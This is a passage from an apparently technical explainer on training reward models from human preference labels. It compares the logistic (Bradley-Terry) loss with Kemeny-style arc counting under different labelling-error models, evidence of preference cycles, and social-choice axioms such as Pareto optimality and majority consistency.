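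Liu and colleagues extend the result to rankings that are not completely random. In their version, each response has a positive weight, and a labeller ranks the responses from best to worst by repeatedly picking one of those remaining with probability proportional to its weight. The weights must stay between two fixed limits as the number of responses grows, so no response can become arbitrarily bad compared with the others.

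Under this model, the chance that a labeller prefers response A to response B is A's weight divided by the sum of the two weights. This is the Bradley-Terry formula, with e^r as the weight. If the weights all differ, a large enough panel would therefore rank any fixed set of responses by weight, with no cycle. The cycles in the theorem come from chance disagreements in a small panel, so the theorem is weak evidence that the preferences of a whole population are cyclic.

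Majority preferences can be cyclic for other reasons, as in the earlier example of three equal groups with rotated rankings. Liu and colleagues also drew random mixtures of the six possible rankings of three responses, and about 6% had cyclic majorities. This figure assumes that every mixture is equally likely, which may not be true of real populations.

A single cycle among hundreds of responses may not matter much in practice. Liu and colleagues give an example in which three responses form a cycle and a fourth beats each of them with 51% to 53% of the votes. The fourth response is the Condorcet winner, so a Kemeny ranking puts it first. It also has the highest average win rate, so minimizing the logistic loss also puts it first when annotators compare every pair equally often. The cycle affects only the order of the other three.

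### How cyclic are real comparisons?

Xing measured the cyclic part of preferences in public votes from the Chatbot Arena leaderboard. Dropping ties and keeping only pairs of models with at least 100 remaining votes left 15,001 votes on 74 pairs drawn from 32 models. The cyclic part accounted for 4.2% of the squared log-odds.

Some of this is chance, because random variation in the votes makes cycle sums non-zero even when the Bradley-Terry model holds. To estimate how much, Xing simulated 2,000 sets of votes from the fitted Bradley-Terry model. Their average cyclic share was 2.5%, and only about 1 in 125 had a share as high as the real one. The evidence was weaker when he counted ties as half a win for each side (p = 0.06).

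A scalar score loses very little on these data. The best single set of scores had an excess logistic loss of 0.0034 bits per comparison, or roughly 0.0013 after correcting for chance. The excess in the running example is 0.18 bits, more than fifty times the uncorrected figure.

However, this analysis compares language models, and each model's results are averaged over many users and prompts. Averaging could cancel out opposite cycles on different prompts, or create a cycle that no single prompt has. The result therefore doesn't show how cyclic people's preferences are among responses to one prompt, which is what matters for a reward model.

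The feedback arc set reported earlier for an AI judge, about 28% of the arcs, includes arcs from both preference cycles and inconsistent answers to the same question. In the running example, the cycle accounts for only 2 of the 10 arcs in the minimum set.

Most preference datasets can't show how common cycles are. A cycle is impossible when a prompt has only two responses, and when it has more but each pair is judged only once, a cycle in the labels is weak evidence of a cycle in the majorities. If we draw one judgement for each pair in the running example, using the shares of 90%, 70% and 60%, the three labels form a cycle 39% of the time, so the real cycle in the majorities doesn't appear in most samples. If people instead followed the fitted Bradley-Terry model, which has no cycle, the labels would still form one 23% of the time. Xing could distinguish real cycles from chance only because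 each pair of models had many votes.

### Models that keep the cyclic part

To predict cyclic preferences, a developer can replace the single score with a model that compares pairs of responses. One option is to feed both responses into a network together, but comparing every pair among K responses then takes on the order of K^2 passes through the network.

The General Preference Model, from *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*, can represent preference cycles because it gives each response a vector (a list of numbers) instead of a single reward. A fixed formula combines two responses' vectors into the log-odds that one is preferred to the other, and swapping the responses changes the sign. In the simplest version, each response is a point on a circle, and the log-odds are proportional to the sine of the angle from one point to the other. Three responses spaced 120 degrees apart form a perfect cycle,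 because each one is 120 degrees ahead of the next.

No fourth response on the circle can beat all three. The three would have to lie within the half-circle ahead of it, but responses within a half-circle have a consistent order and cannot form a cycle. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) prove in *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* that representing both a three-response cycle and a response that beats all three requires a vector of at least four numbers. They also prove that for any fixed vector length, there is a more complicated cycle for which no response can beat all the members.

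Their Hybrid Reward-Cyclic model adds an ordinary reward to the vectors. The log-odds become r(i) - r(j) plus the cyclic term from the General Preference Model. Because the cyclic term is bounded, a response with a high enough reward can beat every member of any cycle. The hybrid can match the running example exactly, with rewards of 0.60, -0.45 and -0.15 for A, B and C and a cyclic term of 1.15 for each comparison around the loop.

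Huang and colleagues tested this on artificial preferences in which three responses form a cycle and a fourth beats them all. If all six pairs are equally common, a scalar reward can get at most five of them right, or 83%. The hybrid and the four-number version of the General Preference Model first reached about 75%, which is what a model gets by learning that the fourth response wins and guessing the rest. They then learned the cycle and approached 100%. The hybrid learned faster than the four-number version and ended with higher accuracy. The two-number version failed to learn the cycle.

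On real data the differences were smaller. Huang and colleagues trained each type of model on the same 80,000 preference pairs and tested it on RewardBench 2, where a model usually has to pick the best of four responses. The table gives the average score of the best version of each type.

| Base model | Bradley-Terry | General Preference Model | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B-it | 55.93% | 56.40% | 57.63% |
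| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 70.10% | 70.08% | 70.95% |

The hybrid leads the better of the other two by 1.23 points on the smaller base model and 0.85 on the larger. Removing single design features from the hybrid changed its average by -1.14 to +0.58 points, so the lead is not much larger than the effect of minor design choices. With Llama, the hybrid also scored lower than Bradley-Terry at mathematics (60.11% against 64.48%).

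A task with a correct answer also provides little evidence about cycles, because a good scalar reward could solve it perfectly. The hybrid's advantage could come from its extra flexibility. Huang and colleagues also found that the average cyclic vector was not zero, although their theory requires it to be, so the cyclic term may have learned some ordinary quality differences.

A model with a cyclic part predicts the result of each comparison, but those predictions don't determine which response to choose when every response loses to another. Developers need an additional rule, such as Nash-based training, in which a language model learns to write responses that beat its own. Huang and colleagues used this kind of training with Gemma-2B-it as the preference model. On Arena-Hard, a set of difficult prompts with an AI judge, the resulting language models had win rates of 40.9% with Bradley-Terry,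 42.1% with the General Preference Model and 46.8% with the hybrid. The hybrid's figure also reflects a new training schedule that emphasised the ordinary reward early on, so the whole difference cannot be attributed to the cyclic part.

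## Which kind of labelling error makes each penalty the right one?

Suppose that each set of responses has a true order and annotators contradict it only by mistake. Young (1995), in *Optimal Voting Rules*, traces this view to the Marquis de Condorcet, who thought voters would all agree on the best choice if they made no errors of judgement. A developer who shares this view can choose the order or scores that make the observed labels most probable. The result is the Kemeny ranking if mistakes are equally likely on every pair, and the logistic fit if they become rarer as the gap in quality grows, in the way the Bradley-Terry model describes.

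### Mistakes that are equally likely on every pair

Suppose each label is wrong with the same probability p, below one half, and that mistakes are independent. If an order violates V of N comparisons, the probability of the labels given that order is

p^V × (1 - p)^(N - V).

Taking the logarithm and reversing the sign gives

N log(1 / (1 - p)) + V log((1 - p) / p).

The first term is the same for every order, so each violation adds the same penalty, log((1 - p) / p), whichever pair it is on. The penalty is 2.20 if 10% of labels are wrong and 0.85 if 30% are. Whatever its size, the most probable order is the one with the fewest violations, so a developer doesn't need to know p.

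Condorcet set out this approach in 1785. According to *Maximum likelihood approach to vote aggregation with variable probabilities*, his method for breaking cycles gives consistent results only for three alternatives. Young (1988) showed in *Condorcet's Theory of Voting* that the correct general solution is Kemeny's rule.

In the running example, the best order violates 10 of 30 comparisons, which suggests an error rate of about a third. At that rate, each additional violation halves the probability of the labels under a given order. If all six orders were equally likely before seeing the labels, A, B, C now has a probability of 75%, C, A, B has 19%, and A, C, B (the order from the logistic loss) has 5%.

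The same argument works for voters who submit whole rankings. In the Mallows model, a ranking's probability is multiplied by a constant below 1 for every pair on which it differs from the true ranking. One way to produce such rankings is to flip each pair in the true ranking with probability p and start again whenever the result contains a cycle. The constant is then p / (1 - p). Nisarg Shah derives the Kemeny ranking from this model in lecture slides, and notes that the rule depends on the assumed distribution of votes.

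If annotators differ in reliability, violating their labels should carry different penalties. The penalty is 2.20 for a label from someone who is wrong 10% of the time, 0.85 for a label from someone who is wrong 30% of the time, and zero for a label from someone who guesses. Arc counting with equal penalties is therefore right only if all annotators are equally reliable.

The most probable order also need not start with the response most likely to be the best. Condorcet believed that a majority winner, if there is one, is most likely to be the best choice, but Young (1988) points out that Borda's rule sometimes gives a sharper estimate. In the earlier example with five voters, C beats both A and B by 3 to 2, and A beats B by 5 to 0. If we treat these as 15 independent judgements, the most probable order at any error rate below one half is C, A, B, which contradicts 4 of them. The other order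 with C first contradicts 9, while the two orders with A first contradict 5 and 6, so A can be more likely than C to be the best once we add up the probabilities of each response's orders. At an error rate of 30%, C is the best response with a probability of 62% and A with 37%. At 45%, A leads by 44% to 40%.

So even someone who accepts the constant-error model might prefer A, the response with the most wins, if labels are very noisy and only the top response matters.

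### Mistakes that become rarer with distance

Misclicks could produce a constant error rate, because they have nothing to do with the responses. Difficulty in judging quality would make the error rate vary with the responses. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, describe an annotator who adds a personal bias to the true value of each response and picks the one with the higher total. If the difference between the two biases follows a logistic distribution, the choices follow the Bradley-Terry model. A normal distribution gives Thurstone's model, which behaves similarly.

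Under Bradley-Terry, an annotator picks the worse of two responses with probability 1 / (1 + e^d), where d is the difference between their true rewards. This probability is 38% when d is 0.5 and 1.8% when d is 4. As shown earlier, minimising the logistic loss gives the most probable rewards under this model.

We can put both models in one formula. If p(d) is the chance of a mistake at distance d, violating a comparison instead of satisfying it at that distance costs

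log((1 - p(d)) / p(d)),

which is the log-odds that the label is right. A constant p gives a constant cost, and the Bradley-Terry p(d) gives a cost of exactly d, the score gap.

Real annotators probably make both kinds of mistake. Suppose they choose at random on 10% of comparisons and follow Bradley-Terry on the rest. The error rate never falls below 5%, so the penalty for a violation can't exceed log 19, or 2.94. The penalty is 0.45 at a distance of 0.5, close to the logistic penalty, and 2.65 at a distance of 4. Beyond that it is nearly constant, as in arc counting.

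The repeat experiment in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* gives a little evidence about which pattern is more realistic. Participants repeated 73.9% of their strong preferences and 58.6% of their slight ones. If each answer was independently wrong with probability p, two answers would agree with probability p^2 + (1 - p)^2, which implies error rates of about 15% for strong preferences and 29% for slight ones. The lower rate for strong preferences suggests that errors depend on distance, but 15% is high for pairs that seemed clearly different, so some errors may also be careless. With only 75 repeated comparisons, neither estimate is precise.

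### A few careless labels

Suppose A is slightly better than B, and both are obviously better than C. Annotators judge each pair 100 times. In a second version of the data, someone has mistakenly flipped five of the labels comparing A with C.

| | Without the careless labels | With them |
|---|---|---|
| A against B | 52 to 48 | 52 to 48 |
| A against C | 99 to 1 | 94 to 6 |
| B against C | 99 to 1 | 99 to 1 |
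| Logistic rewards for A, B, C | 4.64, 4.56, 0 | 3.31, 3.33, 0 |
| Violations of A, B, C | 50 | 55 |
| Violations of B, A, C | 54 | 59 |

The careless labels put B above A in the logistic fit, although no judgement between A and B changed. They also shrink the distance between the good responses and C by about 1.3. At the original distance, Bradley-Terry predicts that annotators will pick C over A less than 1% of the time. Six such labels are therefore strong evidence under Bradley-Terry that A is not so much better than C, while the constant-error model treats them only as mistakes.

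Arc counting still ranks A first, and would until annotators had flipped about half of the labels on A against C. It is less robust on the close pair, where three flipped labels would turn 52 to 48 into 49 to 51 and put B first. The 52 to 48 majority could also be due to chance. With a hundred times as many judgements and the same shares, the majority would be very unlikely to be due to chance, but the logistic fit would still put B first.

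### Too few comparisons

Suppose the true order is A, B, C and annotators follow the Bradley-Terry model. They prefer A to C in four out of five judgements and B to C in three out of five, and never compare A with B. The orders A, B, C and B, A, C both violate three comparisons, so arc counting ties them. The logistic fit puts A 1.39 above C and B 0.41 above C, which recovers the true order.

This was partly luck, because five judgements can easily mislead. If the true chances of beating C are 80% for A and 60% for B, we can calculate how often each method would order A and B correctly in repeated samples.

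| | Correct | Tied | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic fit | 64% | 21% | 14% |
| Arc counting | 30% | 66% | 4% |

If a coin toss settles the ties, the logistic fit is right 75% of the time and arc counting 63%. Arc counting is right only in samples where C happens to beat B, so in those samples it ranks B and C in the wrong order.

The size of a win contains information about distance only if errors depend on distance. If errors were equally likely on every pair, A and B would have equal chances against C. The difference between 4 to 1 and 3 to 2 would be pure chance, and the tie from arc counting would be the right answer.

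### What using the wrong model costs

Computer scientists call the constant-error setting noisy sorting. If every pair gets the same number of judgements, the logistic loss still recovers the true order, given enough data. Suppose the better response wins 60% of the time in every pair. With three responses, the average win rates are 60%, 50% and 40%, and the logistic loss ranks them in that order. Its rewards are 0.27, 0 and -0.27, which predict win rates of 57% for neighbours and 63% for the outer pair, when the true figure is 60% for both. The distances between the rewards are an artefact of the wrong model.

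The wrong model requires more data. Suppose K responses have n judgements on every pair, all fairly close to 50-50, and we want to know which of two neighbours in the ranking, X and Y, is better. Once the rest of the order is settled, a Kemeny ranking uses only their direct comparisons, whereas the logistic loss uses their win totals. The variance of X's lead over Y in total wins is about n from the direct comparisons plus n/2 from each of the other K - 2 responses, or nK/2 in total.

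Under constant errors, X and Y are equally likely to beat any given other response. Including comparisons with those responses multiplies the variance by K/2 but adds nothing to X's expected lead, so the logistic loss needs K/2 times as many judgements for the same reliability. Under Bradley-Terry, X is also slightly more likely than Y to beat each of the others. Including those comparisons then multiplies both the expected lead and the variance by K/2, so using only direct comparisons of X and Y requires K/2 times as many judgements. With ten responses, either method needs about five times as much data when the other one's error model is true.

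### When the logistic loss still finds the true order

The result for noisy sorting is a special case of a more general one. Tang, Wang and Jin (2025), in *Is Elo Rating Reliable?*, distinguish two conditions on how often each item beats each other one:

- Weak stochastic transitivity: if X is above Y in the true order, X beats Y at least half the time.
- Strong stochastic transitivity: if X is above Y, X does at least as well as Y against every opponent.

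Bradley-Terry implies the strong condition, which implies the weak one. Noisy sorting satisfies the strong condition without following Bradley-Terry. When the strong condition holds and all pairs are equally common, the average win rates are in the true order, and so are the fitted rewards. The weak condition does not guarantee this order. The earlier example with majorities of 60%, 60% and 90% satisfies it, but B ranks first because it beats C more often than A does.

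Rajkumar and Agarwal had already proved a similar result in *A Statistical Convergence Perspective of Algorithms for Rank Aggregation from Pairwise Data* (2014). They showed that, given enough data, Bradley-Terry fitting and a version of the Borda count find an optimal ranking whenever a "low-noise" condition holds. Data that follow the Bradley-Terry model always meet this condition, as do some other data. Duchi and colleagues use the same name for a condition in a different setting. Rajkumar and Agarwal also proposed a method based on support vector machines that works under an even more general condition.

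Arc counting needs only the weak condition, provided that every label is more likely to be right than wrong and every pair gets enough judgements. The majority for each pair then agrees with the true order, so that order has the fewest violations. The error rate and the number of judgements can vary between pairs. This is an advantage when the pattern of errors is unknown, but it depends on unlimited data. The earlier calculation shows how much arc counting can lose when data are limited.

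Uneven comparisons can mislead the logistic loss even under the strong condition. The three-response example from Duchi and colleagues does not show this, because there B does better than A against C. Tang, Wang and Jin give an example with five players, whose true order is 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, and only four of the ten possible pairings:

| Pairing | Win rate of the first player |
|---|---|
| 1 against 2 | 99% |
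| 2 against 4 | 70% |
| 4 against 5 | 51% |
| 3 against 5 | 99% |

The Bradley-Terry fit matches all four figures but gives player 2 a score of 0.89 and player 3 a score of 4.60, even though player 2 would beat player 3 60% of the time. The fit goes wrong because it assumes that a player who almost always beats player 5 must also be far better than player 4. After 10,000 simulated games, the 90% confidence intervals for players 2 and 3 were far apart, so the scores looked reliable. Arc counting only places player 3 above player 5 and leaves four possible orders tied.

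### How badly does Bradley-Terry fit real data?

Tang, Wang and Jin tested the Bradley-Terry model on eight datasets, including chess, tennis and votes from Chatbot Arena. They fitted scores to half of the data and checked whether adding those scores improved the predictions of a second Bradley-Terry model fitted to the other half. If Bradley-Terry were true, the added scores would not help, because the second model already has a free score for each player. The test rejected Bradley-Terry with high confidence on most of the datasets.

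On Chatbot Arena, this first version of the test did not reject the model. A second version, designed to detect cyclic patterns, rejected it with a p-value of 0.001. Trying a second test after the first does not reject makes a false alarm more likely, but Xing's separate analysis of Arena votes also found a small departure from Bradley-Terry.

Even a statistically clear departure from a model's assumptions can matter little. Tang, Wang and Jin compared Elo with methods that can represent cycles, using each to predict every game from the games before it. On Chatbot Arena, the average logistic loss was 0.6607 for Elo, 0.6611 for a rating with several numbers per player and 0.6619 for a separate win rate for each pair. Elo also beat both alternatives on Renju, tennis, Scrabble and StarCraft, but lost to both on the card game Hearthstone.

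They attribute Elo's success mainly to sparse data. In simulations with preferences that were transitive but did not follow Bradley-Terry, Elo predicted well with 1,000 players and about 200 games each. With 100 players and about 2,000 games each, more flexible methods could predict better. Each method's accuracy at ordering pairs of players followed the same pattern.

Reward-model data are much sparser still. Sun and colleagues note that N responses typically come with only N/2 comparisons, too few to estimate a separate score for each response. Reward models instead compute scores from embeddings, so that similar responses get similar scores. Sun and colleagues prove that under Bradley-Terry errors and some smoothness conditions, such a model converges to the true rewards up to a constant. They favour comparing responses that are fairly close in reward, because when responses are far apart,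 nearly every label is the same, and small errors in the estimated share of labels favouring one response become large errors in the estimated reward gap.

### Does a reward need more than the right order?

Sun and colleagues argue that a reward model doesn't have to estimate distances, because any increasing transformation of the true reward would select the same response in best-of-N sampling. They call preserving the true order "order consistency", and propose training the model to agree with the annotators' labels to achieve it.

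There is a proven lower bound on how often a model that agrees with the labels orders pairs correctly, but it requires very clean labels. For example, a model that agrees with 99.75% of the labels is guaranteed to order roughly 75% of pairs correctly if annotators are right at least 97.3% of the time on practically every pair. Typical preference labels are much noisier. The arc-counting argument supports the same idea without requiring such clean labels. It shows that, with unlimited data, arc counting finds the true order whenever labels are right more often than wrong.

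Sun and colleagues replace the Bradley-Terry loss with an ordinary classifier that takes one response at a time and predicts whether annotators chose or rejected it. The log-odds of being chosen serve as the reward. They can therefore use standard tools such as LightGBM, which combines many decision trees.

This classifier estimates how often a response wins against the responses it is compared with, which is different from arc counting. In the running example, it would learn win rates of 65% for A, 40% for B and 45% for C, which gives the order A, C, B, the same as the logistic loss.

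Sun and colleagues compared the methods on Anthropic's datasets of helpful and harmless dialogue, using three language models with two to eight billion parameters and a fine-tuned version of each. They treated an existing reward model's scores as the true reward and used them to generate labels with Bradley-Terry errors. They then trained small neural networks and LightGBM models on embeddings of the responses, used each one to pick the best of 500 responses, and measured the true reward of the pick. They varied the number of labels from 5,000 to 40,000 and the share of wrong labels from 5% to 38%.

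The classifiers generally did better than the Bradley-Terry models, most clearly with noisy labels, but the Bradley-Terry models did better when fewer than 10% of the labels were wrong. The classifiers' lead with noisy labels is surprising because the artificial errors followed the Bradley-Terry model exactly. Maximum likelihood with the correct model is hard to beat with unlimited data, but evidently it may not be the best method with 40,000 noisy labels and a neural network. The experiment didn't include constant errors, so it provides no evidence about misclicks.

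Sun and colleagues did not train policies on these rewards with reinforcement learning, because doing so for more than 12,000 set-ups would have taken too much compute. Their argument doesn't apply to reinforcement learning, because the optimal policy also depends on the sizes of the reward gaps.

Suppose the true rewards of A, B and C are 3, 2.9 and 0, beta is 1, and the reference model generates A 1% of the time, B 49% and C 50%. The next table compares the true rewards with transformed rewards that keep this order and with rewards that rank B above A.

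| Rewards for A, B, C | Order | Probability of A | Probability of B | Probability of C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 2.9, 0 | correct | 2% | 93% | 5% |
| 3, 0.1, 0 | correct | 16% | 44% | 40% |
| 2.9, 3, 0 | A and B swapped | 2% | 94% | 5% |

With the second set of rewards, the policy produces the bad response 40% of the time, even though the rewards rank the responses perfectly. The third set contains a mistake, but it leads to almost the same policy as the true rewards.

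If annotators make mistakes at a constant rate, no method can recover the gaps between rewards from comparisons, because any two sets of true rewards with the same order produce the same pattern of labels. Under Bradley-Terry, the error rates reveal the gaps, but only relative to how reliably annotators can tell the responses apart. Sun and colleagues generate artificial labels using a parameter that sets this reliability. Given enough data, raising it from 0.5 to 3 would multiply every fitted reward gap by six, even though the quality of the responses hasn't changed. A policy trained with the same beta would then move much further from the reference model.

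## Which penalty respects what people agree on?

People who disagree may want different things, and then there is no true order to recover. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) argue in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* that developers should in that case judge a method as voting theorists do, by whether it obeys certain axioms. These are conditions that a reasonable method should always meet, such as never reversing a preference that everybody shares. If a model can give any response any score, arc counting does better than the logistic loss on two basic axioms. If the model computes its scores from a limited set of features, both penalties can reverse a unanimous preference.

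### Two axioms

Pareto optimality requires that if everyone prefers one response to another, the method ranks the preferred response higher. Pairwise majority consistency requires the method to return the ranking that agrees with the majority on every pair, if one exists. No such ranking exists when the majorities form a cycle, as they do in the running example, so no method can violate this requirement there.

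In the earlier example with five voters, majority consistency requires the order C, A, B, which agrees with all three majorities. Pareto optimality requires A above B, because all five voters prefer A to B. The logistic loss returns A, C, B, which satisfies Pareto optimality but violates majority consistency, because a majority prefers C to A.

To see why the logistic loss respects unanimous preferences, suppose everyone ranks all the responses and prefers X to Y. Anyone who ranks Y above a third response must also rank X above it, so X wins at least as many comparisons as Y against every third response. X also wins all its comparisons with Y, so it has more wins in total. The logistic loss orders responses by total wins here (the Borda order), so X gets a higher reward.

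Ge and colleagues report that Noothigattu, Peters and Procaccia (2020) had already found that Bradley-Terry fitting with unrestricted rewards satisfies Pareto optimality but not majority consistency. The 2020 counterexample to majority consistency depended on comparing some pairs more often than others. The five-voter example shows that majority consistency can also fail when every pair is compared equally often.

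The Kemeny ranking meets majority consistency because a ranking that agrees with every majority violates only the minority judgements, and every other ranking violates more. *Consistent ranking* describes Kemeny's rule as a natural extension of majority rule and notes that positional scoring rules, such as the Borda count, inherently conflict with majority decisions. According to Ge and colleagues, every standard voting rule meets Pareto optimality in this setting, so the Kemeny ranking satisfies both axioms.

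These results assume that everyone has ranked every option. In the earlier example with 100 judgements, the only person who compared B with C preferred B, but the logistic loss ranked C higher.

### When the reward is a weighted sum of features

A reward model computes its scores from a response's embedding. Ge and colleagues study the simplest case, where the reward is a weighted sum of the embedding's numbers, which are called features. The final layer of a reward model works this way if the rest of the network stays fixed. Ge and colleagues assume that each person's ranking also comes from some set of weights on these features.

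When there are few features and many responses, some rankings do not result from any choice of weights. Ge and colleagues call a ranking feasible if some weights produce it, and they require majority consistency only when the ranking that agrees with every majority is feasible.

They prove that many convex losses fail both axioms in this setting, even when every person has ranked every response. The result covers any convex loss that is lower for some gap than for a tie, as long as the loss is strictly convex or never falls as a violation gets worse. Examples are the logistic and hinge losses and IPO's squared loss.

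Their proof starts with three responses, A, B and C, and adds a near-copy of each. The table gives a version with two features. Two people weight the features 1 and 2, and rank the responses A, A2, B, B2, C2, C. A third person weights them -1 and 0, and ranks them C2, C, B2, B, A2, A. (Ge and colleagues give the larger group weights of 1 and 1, but with their features these would put C2 below C.)

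| Response | Features | Fitted reward, logistic loss |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2, 1 | 0.94 |
| A2 | 1.9, 1 | 0.90 |
| B | 1, 1 | 0.54 |
| B2 | 0.9, 1 | 0.50 |
| C | 0, 0 | 0 |
| C2 | -0.1, 0.1 | -0.02 |

All three people prefer C2 to C, but the fitted rewards put C higher. This breaks Pareto optimality. It also breaks majority consistency, because two of the three people share a ranking that the model could have returned.

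The logistic loss makes this mistake because it depends on the sizes of the gaps. C2 ranks above C only if the second weight is larger than the first. The gap between A and B equals the first weight, and the gap between B and C equals the sum of the two weights, so a larger second weight would make the second gap more than twice the first. But people split 2 to 1 on both pairs, so the loss is lower when the gaps are similar in size. It is lowest with weights of 0.39 and 0.15, which do not rank C2 above C.

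Reversing the unanimous preference creates three violations, which add only about 0.07 to the logistic loss because C and C2 are so similar that the gap between them is 0.025. Arc counting adds 3 for the same violations and therefore returns the majority's ranking, which violates 14 of the 45 judgements. The ranking from the logistic loss violates 17.

*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) warns that policy optimisation can magnify small errors in the reward. A mistake between two near-copies can therefore matter, even though a developer might not mind it at first. If the reference model makes C and C2 equally likely, the optimal policy makes C 1.3 times as likely as C2 at beta = 0.1 and 12 times as likely at beta = 0.01.

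### Arc counting can also overrule everyone

Ge and colleagues also prove that linear Kemeny, which picks the feasible ranking with the fewest violations, fails Pareto optimality, so using an ordinal penalty is not enough to make linear rewards safe.

The example has six people, seven features and 20 responses in seven groups. The first group has two responses and each of the others has three. Everyone ranks the groups in the same order, so people can disagree only about the order within a group, which depends on two of the seven feature weights. The first group is in its standard order if the first weight exceeds the second, the second group if the second weight exceeds the third, and so on up to the seventh group, which is in its standard order if the seventh weight exceeds the first. No set of weights can meet all seven conditions, because the first weight would have to exceed itself.

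Any feasible ranking must therefore reverse at least one group. Each of the six people reverses a different group of three, and all six keep the first group in its standard order.

| Group that the ranking reverses | Violations in that group | Violations in the other groups | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The group of two | 6 | 18 | 24 |
| One group of three | 15 | 15 | 30 |

The group of three contains three pairs, and five people object to reversing each one, so reversing them all violates 15 judgements. Reversing the only pair in the group of two violates six. Linear Kemeny chooses the option that violates fewer judgements, so it reverses the group of two, even though all six people object.

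The outcome depends on how many responses are in each group. If all seven groups had two responses, reversing a group on which people split 5 to 1 would add four violations, while reversing the unanimous group would still add six. Linear Kemeny would then respect the unanimous preference. Adding a third response to a group triples the number of comparisons on which people express their views, even though the same number of people hold each view.

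Linear Kemeny still meets majority consistency. If a feasible ranking agrees with every majority, it has the fewest violations of all rankings, and so the fewest of the feasible ones. In the example, for each pair, five or six people agree with the standard order, but that order isn't feasible, so the axiom doesn't apply.

### Replacing the votes with majority verdicts

Ge and colleagues also tried keeping an ordinary loss and changing the data. For each pair, they replaced all the judgements with one comparison favouring the majority's choice, then minimised the loss over these comparisons. This method meets majority consistency with any loss that never falls as a violation gets worse, including the logistic and hinge losses.

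In the example with near-copies, weights of 1 and 2 satisfy all fifteen majority verdicts. Multiplying both weights by a large enough number widens every gap and brings the total logistic loss as close to zero as we like. Any ranking that contradicts a verdict has a loss of at least 0.69, so it can't come close to zero. The cardinal shape of the loss does no harm here because nothing contradicts the verdicts. The drawback, as with the remedy of Duchi and colleagues, is that the gaps grow without limit.

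Majority verdicts also don't show which preferences are unanimous, because votes of 5 to 0 and 3 to 2 give the same verdict. Ge and colleagues prove that, with linear rewards, every rule that uses only majority verdicts fails Pareto optimality.

The proof uses five people, four features and nine responses. Eight of the responses have a single non-zero feature, equal to 1 or -1. The ninth, S, has a value of 1/5 for every feature, and a majority prefers it to each of the others. But S cannot rank first under any choice of weights. Its reward is a fifth of the sum of the four weights, so it is at most four fifths of the largest absolute weight. One of the other eight responses always has a reward equal to that largest absolute weight.

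Every feasible ranking therefore puts some response T above S. For each possible T, Ge and colleagues construct a set of five rankings, one per person, that produces the same majority verdicts and in which all five people prefer S to T. A rule that uses only the verdicts returns the same ranking for every set, so whichever T it puts above S, it reverses a unanimous preference in one of them.

This theorem does not apply to arc counting on the original judgements, which uses the size of each majority. Arc counting still fails, because overruling a unanimous preference can incur a smaller penalty than overruling several divided ones.

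Ge and colleagues adapt the Copeland rule, which ranks responses by how many others they beat by majority, to satisfy both axioms. Their leximax Copeland rule gives first place to the response with the highest Copeland score among those that some weights can put first. It then fills second place in the same way while keeping the first fixed, and so on. This version uses only majority preferences, so it fails Pareto optimality. They therefore also require the ranking to respect every unanimous preference. This is always possible, because each person's own ranking is feasible and respects all unanimous preferences.

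The resulting rule meets both axioms. It also ranks a response first whenever more than half of the people do, and the winning response stays first if someone moves it up in their ranking. The rule is fast to compute because checking whether some weights fit a partly filled ranking is a linear programming problem, and the number of checks is at most roughly the square of the number of responses.

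On the 20 responses, the rule puts the first six groups in their standard order and reverses the last. This keeps the unanimous preference but violates 30 comparisons, compared with 24 for linear Kemeny. On the running example, each response beats exactly one rival, so all three have the same Copeland score and the ranking depends on how the developer breaks ties.

The rule can also change its ranking when two datasets that each give the same ranking are combined. Linear Kemeny keeps the shared ranking, because the violations in the two datasets add up. Ge and colleagues show that Copeland scores can rank a above b in each of two groups of voters but b above a when the groups vote together.

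Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*, find that majority verdicts work better when the model can set every reward freely. Every pair has one comparison and more wins mean a higher reward, so the logistic loss returns the Copeland order, for the same reason that it returns the Borda order on ordinary data. In the example with five voters, C beats both rivals and A beats one, so the order is C, A, B, as majority consistency requires. The order also respects unanimous preferences, because if everyone prefers X to Y, X beats Y and every response that Y beats.

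The next table assumes that everyone ranks every response.

| Rewards | Method | Pareto optimality | Majority consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted | Logistic loss | yes | no |
| Unrestricted | Kemeny ranking | yes | yes |
| Unrestricted | Logistic loss on majority verdicts | yes | yes |
| Linear | Logistic loss | no | no |
| Linear | Kemeny ranking | no | yes |
| Linear | Logistic loss on majority verdicts | no | yes |
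| Linear | Leximax Copeland with unanimity required | yes | yes |

With either kind of reward, the logistic loss on majority verdicts does as well on these two axioms as arc counting does on the full data. A developer who cares only about majority consistency could therefore relabel the data with majority verdicts and keep the usual loss. However, verdicts discard the size of each majority. In the running example, this leaves a balanced cycle, and the logistic loss gives every response the same reward.

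### Does one label per pair solve the problem?

Xiao and colleagues argue that RLHF works well in practice, even though its reward model fails such basic tests, because developers usually collect only one label per pair. They prove that if exactly one person has judged each pair and the model can set every reward freely, the logistic loss meets majority consistency and ranks a Condorcet winner first whenever one exists.

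This is consistent with the Borda result. The Borda order went against a majority in the earlier examples because some victories were larger than others. With one label per pair, every victory is 1 to 0, so the Borda and Copeland orders are identical. A response that beats all K - 1 rivals ranks first in both, because every other response has at least one loss.

The weakness of this defence is that the "majority" on each pair is a single person. In the earlier example where 60% prefer A to B, 60% prefer A to C and 90% prefer B to C, A is the Condorcet winner. If we draw one label for each pair, A beats both others in 36% of samples, and so does B. C beats both in 4%, and the labels form a cycle in the remaining 24%. The logistic loss follows the labels, so it favours B as often as A.

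A reward model generalises across similar prompts, so one label on each of a hundred such prompts can have much the same effect as a hundred judgements on one pair. The sizes of the majorities then influence the rewards again, and the ranking learned with the logistic loss moves back towards the Borda order.

Xiao and colleagues have in mind OpenAI's practice of showing labellers between four and nine responses to each prompt. If one labeller ranks them all, the labels are consistent, and arc counting and the logistic loss both return that ranking. The theorem matters more when different people judge different pairs, or when one person's judgements form a cycle. If the labels are A over B, B over C and C over A, every ranking violates at least one of them, even though all three are unanimous.

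Xiao and colleagues regard the good behaviour with single labels as largely incidental, a result of limited labelling budgets. They recommend that developers who collect several labels per pair use the majority verdict.

### Would a more flexible model help?

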